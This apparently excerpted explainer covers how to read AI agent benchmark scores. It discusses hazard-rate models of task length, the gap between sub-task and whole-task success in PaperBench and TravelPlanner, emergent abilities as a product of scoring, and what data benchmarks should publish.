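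Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) withdrew the hypothesis after another researcher fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, to METR's data. Under this distribution, the hazard is constant if the shape parameter k is 1, falls as a task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. The estimates of k were mostly around 0.6 for AI agents and about 0.37 for humans.

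The table compares the two curves for an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour.

| Time a person needs | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Falling hazard (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 93% | 84% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 20% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 9% |

With k at 0.6, the agent does better on long tasks than a constant hazard predicts but worse on short ones. The longest task it could complete 99% of the time would take a person three seconds, compared with 52 seconds under a constant hazard.

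Neither figure is a reliable estimate for real agents. Ord notes that the type of curve METR uses fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve, and that the 99% horizons from the two curves differ by a factor of 20. We have too little data on very short and very long tasks to choose between the curves.

### Does the hazard really fall during a run?

The Weibull result could come from a mix of easier and harder tasks, even if an agent doesn't become less likely to fail as it works. Suppose half of an agent's tasks have a half-life of four hours and the other half have a half-life of 15 minutes. The agent would complete 45% of one-hour tasks, 36% of two-hour tasks and 25% of four-hour tasks. If every task had the same constant hazard, a 45% success rate at one hour would imply 20% at two hours and 4% at four hours. The hazard appears to fall with length, although it is constant within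 each task, because almost all the agent's successes on long tasks are on the easier kind.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that this problem is general. METR's curves have the form 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), where t is task length, h is the length at which the success rate is 50%, and β measures how steeply success falls. Any such curve with β of 1 or less could come from a mixture of tasks that each have a constant hazard, or from tasks whose hazard rises. In Zhao's model, a fitted Weibull shape of 0.6 shows only that the true shape within a task is at least 0.6.

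Repeated attempts at the same task can help show whether the hazard is constant. If it is, attempting a one-hour task twice carries the same total risk as attempting an equally difficult two-hour task once. An agent should therefore succeed on both attempts at a one-hour task as often as it succeeds on a single attempt at a two-hour task. In the example with two kinds of task, both rates are 36%. If the agent succeeds on both one-hour attempts more often than on the two-hour task, doubling the length adds more risk than repeating the task, so the hazard must rise during the task.

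Zhao applied this test to two releases of METR's data, covering 33 and 20 models, and found no evidence that the hazard falls. In the main analysis, there was some evidence that it rises for all five of the most capable models in the older release and for nine of the ten most capable in the newer one. But when Zhao used only tasks for which METR had measured human completion times instead of estimating them, there was no such evidence for any of those ten models.

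Another analysis that Zhao cites gives a similar result. The length of task an agent can complete four times out of four is about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than its ordinary 50% horizon, whereas with a constant hazard it would be four times shorter.

METR's data never include the same task at two lengths, which weakens all of these tests. To interpret the results as changes during a run, Zhao has to assume that the first hour of a long task is as hard as a one-hour task. If long tasks are harder from the start, success will fall steeply with length even if the hazard is constant within each run.

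Zhao checked this assumption with a simpler task in which every step is visible. A model starts with a number, multiplies it by the first number in one list and adds the first number in another, then repeats this with the next pair. The 24-step version is the first half of the 48-step version. Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs (87%) when they were the whole task, but in 573 of 800 (72%) when 24 more steps followed. For gpt-oss-20b, the success rate on the first 48 steps was 32 percentage points lower when the task had 96 steps than when it had 48.

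The extra difficulty came largely from the longer lists in the prompt. They accounted for most of the effect for Qwen3-8B, despite adding only 144 tokens (word fragments), and about half for gpt-oss-20b. The difficulty didn't depend on earlier mistakes. In one experiment, among runs with no earlier error, Qwen3-8B's failure rate for steps 19 to 24 was 2% in the 24-step task and 13% in the 48-step task.

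A part score from a short task can therefore be too high for the same part in a longer task, which would push whole-task success below the product baseline instead of above it. It is unclear how often this happens in practice, since Zhao tested only two models on one kind of arithmetic. Nobody has yet shown whether agent tasks that take people longer also tend to be harder from the first step.

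## How should a published sub-task score be read?

A sub-task score on its own is weak evidence of how many whole tasks a model can complete. If every task has three sub-problems, a model that solves 60% of all sub-problems may complete anywhere from 0% to 60% of the tasks. Readers often see only the sub-task score, as on Epoch AI's SciCode page.

### What 60% can mean

Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks with three equally hard parts each, and a model attempts all three parts of a task in the same run. It solves 180 of the 300 parts. If those 180 parts make up 60 complete tasks, the whole-task success rate is 60%. If the model solves two parts in 80 tasks and one part in the other 20, it has still solved 180 parts but completed no tasks. If it has an independent 60% chance of solving each part, it completes about 22 tasks on average (0.6³ = 21.6%).

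A few more facts would narrow the range:

- **The number of tasks with no solved parts.** If there are 25 of these, the 180 solved parts belong to the other 75 tasks. An incomplete task has at most two solved parts, so at least 30 of the 75 must be complete. Each of the 75 has at least one solved part, so no more than 52 can be.
- **How often two parts succeed together.** If every pair of parts succeeds together in 50 tasks, the model completes between 40 and 50 tasks.
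- **The success rate on each part.** If the parts are not equally hard, and the rates are 90%, 80% and 10%, the average is still 60%, but the model can't complete more than 10% of the tasks.

None of these limits hold if the 60% comes from parts tested alone.

### Averaging over parts or over tasks

It may also not be clear from an average score whether it was taken over parts or over tasks, and the two can differ widely. Suppose a benchmark has one task with a single part and another with nine parts, and a model solves the first task but fails every part of the second. It scores 10% if the benchmark averages over parts, and 50% if it averages the two tasks' scores of 100% and 0%. If the model had instead failed the first task and solved every part of the second, it would score 90% by parts and still 50% by tasks.

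Real tasks can differ even more in size. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) asks agents to replicate 20 machine-learning papers and checks each attempt against a list of 69 to 1,963 requirements, depending on the paper. The overall score is an average across papers, so each paper counts equally. If all 8,316 requirements counted equally instead, one paper would make up 24% of the score and another less than 1%.

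### Partial credit in PaperBench

In PaperBench, an agent gets a research paper and must write code from scratch to reproduce its experiments. For each paper, Starace and colleagues worked with one of the paper's authors on a rubric, a tree that divides the replication into smaller and smaller requirements. A language model marks each requirement at the tips of the tree as passed or failed. Each branch gets the weighted average of the scores directly below it. For example, if a branch has two requirements with weights of 3 and 1, and the agent passes only the first, the branch scores 75%. The score at the root is the agent's score for the paper.

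An agent gets 100% only if it meets every requirement, so any lower score for a paper means an incomplete replication. An average over many papers is harder to interpret. The best agent in the main tests, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 21.0%. It could have reached that average by completing a fifth of its replications, or by earning only partial scores and completing none. Its highest score on any run was 45.9%, so it completed none.

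Almost all of the agent's 21.0% came from code that the judge had read and marked correct, so the score also doesn't mean that the agent was a fifth of the way to a working replication. The agent scored 35.4% on requirements for writing code, 1.8% on running the experiments and 0.7% on matching the paper's results. Starace and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can fully establish whether code is correct without running it. Their judge was also least reliable on the code requirements. Measured against human grades, its F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, was 0.72 for code and 0.94 for results.

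A higher overall score doesn't guarantee more replicated results either. When prevented from stopping early, OpenAI's o1 averaged 24.4% overall but scored 0.0% on matching results. A cheaper version of the benchmark, PaperBench Code-Dev, grades only the code, and o1's scores on it correlated only 0.48 with its full scores. The code score accounted for less than a quarter of the variation in the full score (0.48² = 0.23), even though the full score includes the code requirements.

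### Constraints met and valid plans in TravelPlanner

*TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports separate scores for parts of the task and for the whole task. Language models plan trips of three to seven days, and a script checks each plan against eight commonsense constraints, such as not repeating a restaurant, and against the user's requirements, such as a budget. The table shows results on 1,000 requests for GPT-4 Turbo, which received all the information it needed, and for a greedy search, a simple program that tries to minimize cost.

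| | GPT-4 Turbo | Greedy search |
|---|---|---|
| Commonsense constraints met | 80.6% | 72.0% |
| Plans that meet all commonsense constraints | 15.2% | 0% |
| User requirements met | 44.3% | 52.4% |
| Plans that meet all user requirements | 23.1% | 31.8% |
| Plans that meet everything | 4.4% | 0% |

The greedy search met 72% of the commonsense constraints but produced no valid plans. A partial-credit score of 72% can therefore mean very little, so benchmarks should include the score of a trivial method.

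Xie and colleagues call the share of constraints met the "micro" pass rate and the share of plans that meet all of them the "macro" pass rate. *LLM-based Personalized Travel Planner* (2026) still uses both. The labels can mislead because "macro" often has another meaning, such as an average of per-paper scores in PaperBench's tests of its judge.

The low macro rates, which count only plans that meet every constraint, don't establish Xie and colleagues' conclusion that agents fail to consider several constraints together. Only about 32% of GPT-4 Turbo's plans respected the minimum number of nights that some accommodation requires, so no more than about 32% could meet all eight commonsense constraints. If failures on the eight constraints were independent, about 12% of plans would meet them all, based on multiplying the pass rates at each level of difficulty and averaging the results. The observed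 rate was slightly higher, at 15.2%, so failures on individual constraints are enough to explain why it was low.

Having many constraints may still have made each one harder to meet, but TravelPlanner can't show this because it never tests a constraint alone. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) cites it as a case where models satisfy single constraints "in isolation" but not jointly, although the single-constraint and joint success rates come from the same plans. The paper also reports that later systems produced valid plans about 10% of the time with stronger reasoning models, and about 65% of the time with added programs that check and criticize the plans.

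### The case for partial credit

On very hard tasks, all-or-nothing scoring may give everyone zero, which makes it useless for tracking progress. In PaperBench, it would have given human experts the same score as the weakest model. Starace and colleagues recruited eight people who had or were studying for a PhD in machine learning. After 48 hours of work, their best attempts at three papers averaged 41.4%, compared with 26.6% for o1. None of these attempts was a complete replication, because the humans averaged 8.9% for matching the papers' results, and one complete replication would have raised that to at least 33%.

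Partial credit also makes it easier to tell weak models apart. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, each with five independent parts, and two models solve 30% and 40% of the parts. The 10-point gap is more than three times its standard error (the typical size of a chance difference), so it is probably real. But the models complete only 0.2% and 1.0% of whole tasks, so each will usually complete at most one of the 100.

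For strong models, part scores are only slightly better than whole-task scores at telling two models apart. If the models solve 90% and 95% of the parts, they complete 59% and 77% of the tasks. The gap is 3.0 standard errors for the part scores and 2.8 for the whole-task scores. These are close because all-or-nothing scoring increases both the difference between the models and the noise.

### Sudden jumps in ability

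"Emergent abilities" are abilities that small models lack and larger ones have, often with an abrupt change. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of these jumps come from the scoring. They assume that a model's chance p of getting one token right, such as one digit of a sum, rises smoothly as models grow. If an answer counts only when all L tokens are right, the success rate is about p^L, which is the product baseline again.

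Raising the success rate on each part from 80% to 95% increases success on a ten-part task from 11% to 60%. The same 15-point gain from 50% to 65% increases it only from 0.1% to 1.3%. Steady improvement on the parts can therefore look like a long period of no progress on the whole task, followed by a sudden jump.

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that tokens aren't independent, but their tests on GPT-3 models fit the prediction. The ability to add four-digit numbers seemed to appear suddenly when they counted only exact answers, but the same answers improved steadily with model size when they counted how many digits needed changing. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance on exact answers, so some apparent zeros had come from tests that were too small. They also produced sudden jumps in image-recognition scores by requiring a model to classify several images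 correctly in a row.

One reply is that users often need the whole answer. Wei points out in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and that partial credit for 37 is unhelpful. A courier quote of $90 instead of $20 has only one wrong digit, but a customer wouldn't consider it nearly right. Wei agrees that a smooth measure would be very valuable if it could predict when models will start giving exact answers, but had seen no substantial evidence that it could.

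It can also be hard to find the right parts to measure. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares a model to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height of the athlete's jump increases gradually, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Jump height is an obvious measure, but for many real tasks nobody knows how to divide the work into predictable parts until someone has solved it. For example, if a coding benchmark's sub-tasks leave out planning, their scores could improve smoothly without measuring the main obstacle.

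Some jumps remain under smoother measures. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models throughout training on two sets of multiple-choice questions. Even the probability that the models gave to the correct answer began to improve only after their error in predicting text fell below a threshold. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all.

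All-or-nothing scoring probably still causes at least some of the steep rise in success on coding tasks with many parts. The rise will be gentler on a benchmark that mixes easy and hard tasks, because success on those tasks rises steeply at different times.

### Forecasting from part scores

A forecaster who looks only at whole-task scores can miss steady progress. On a benchmark of 65 tasks, the lowest score above zero is 1.5%. A model's part score on ten-part tasks could rise from 50% to 65% without the model completing any of them. Part scores can also make progress look slower than it is, since small gains near 100% can greatly raise the completion rate on long tasks.

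Part scores can also make a model seem closer to completing whole tasks than it is. A score of 80% on the parts implies only 11% on ten-part tasks. If the failures come from connecting the parts, further gains on the parts may hardly help. For example, the small model in CodeWalk improved greatly on single bugs but barely on groups of three.

A forecast based on the part score would also miss any change in how failures cluster. In the three-part example, such a change could raise the whole-task rate from 22% to 60%.

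Schaeffer and colleagues recommend smooth measures for forecasting, or a lot of test data if the measure is all-or-nothing. A reasonable method is to forecast the sub-task score, estimate from existing models how sub-task scores relate to whole-task scores, and test that relationship on a newer model. This should work best when the newer model fails for the same reasons as the older ones.

### What a benchmark should publish

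Seven kinds of data would let readers judge how well sub-task scores predict success on whole tasks. CodeWalk and APIFlow-Bench come closest to publishing all of them.

| What to publish | Where it is available | Wrong inference it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated and joined scores on the same items | CodeWalk, for some bugs; APIFlow-Bench, within the same simulated systems | Joining causes the failures, when the joined tasks may simply have harder parts |
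| Gold-prefix and carried-over scores on the same items | ChainSWE | A model can't do the later parts, when its own earlier mistakes may be the cause |
| The result of every part in every task | APIFlow-Bench, after further analysis of its transcripts | Models with equal part scores complete equally many tasks |
| Chain lengths | CodeWalk, APIFlow-Bench, ChainSWE, SciCode | A part score of 60% means the same for three parts (22% under independence) as for ten (0.6%) |
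| The product baseline | APIFlow-Bench; CodeWalk, for some results | Any gap between part and whole scores is a failure to combine the parts |
| Intervals that respect grouping | APIFlow-Bench | Small differences between models are real |
| Repeated runs | APIFlow-Bench (five per task), PaperBench (three) | One lucky or unlucky attempt shows what a model can do |

The most useful item is the result of every part of every task, because readers can calculate several of the others from it. For 100 three-part tasks, these results fit in a table with 100 rows and three columns. Benchmark makers may hesitate to release detailed results in case the answers leak. Wan and colleagues reduced this risk in APIFlow-Bench. In nearly all of its tasks, an agent passes only if it obtained a particular value through the required calls, so knowing the answer isn't enough. They acknowledge that developers could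 still train models on the released solutions.

The product baseline should accompany every joined score. In discussing CodeWalk, Fang and colleagues report the baseline for bug repair and for GPT-5.6 Sol's proofs, but not for complexity analysis, where both frontier models score above it.

Intervals need to account for grouping because results from the same task or system tend to be similar. Wan and colleagues draw 2,000 random samples of whole simulated systems, allowing repeats within a sample, recalculate the score for each, and use the middle 90% of those scores as the interval. They estimate that treating each model's 55 runs on the longest chains as independent would make the intervals about half as wide.

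PaperBench reports a standard error of 0.8 percentage points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which reflects only the variation between repeated runs on the same 20 papers. But the agent's average score ranges from 5% to 41% across those papers, so the standard error is about 2 points if they are treated as a sample of the papers the agent might have to replicate.

Repeated runs matter because single attempts vary widely. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's three attempts at one PaperBench paper scored 12.8%, 10.3% and 36.4%. In CodeWalk, repeated runs of each bug and each joined task would help separate real composition failures from bad luck.

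What a score means also depends on how the benchmark summarizes repeated runs. Princeton HAL's *Methodology* defines a consistency score for each task from the variance of its results. With the formula as written, a task scores 1 if every run has the same outcome and effectively 0 otherwise, so four successes in five runs count the same as two in five. An agent that fails every task every time gets a perfect consistency score, so the measure is useful only alongside the success rate.
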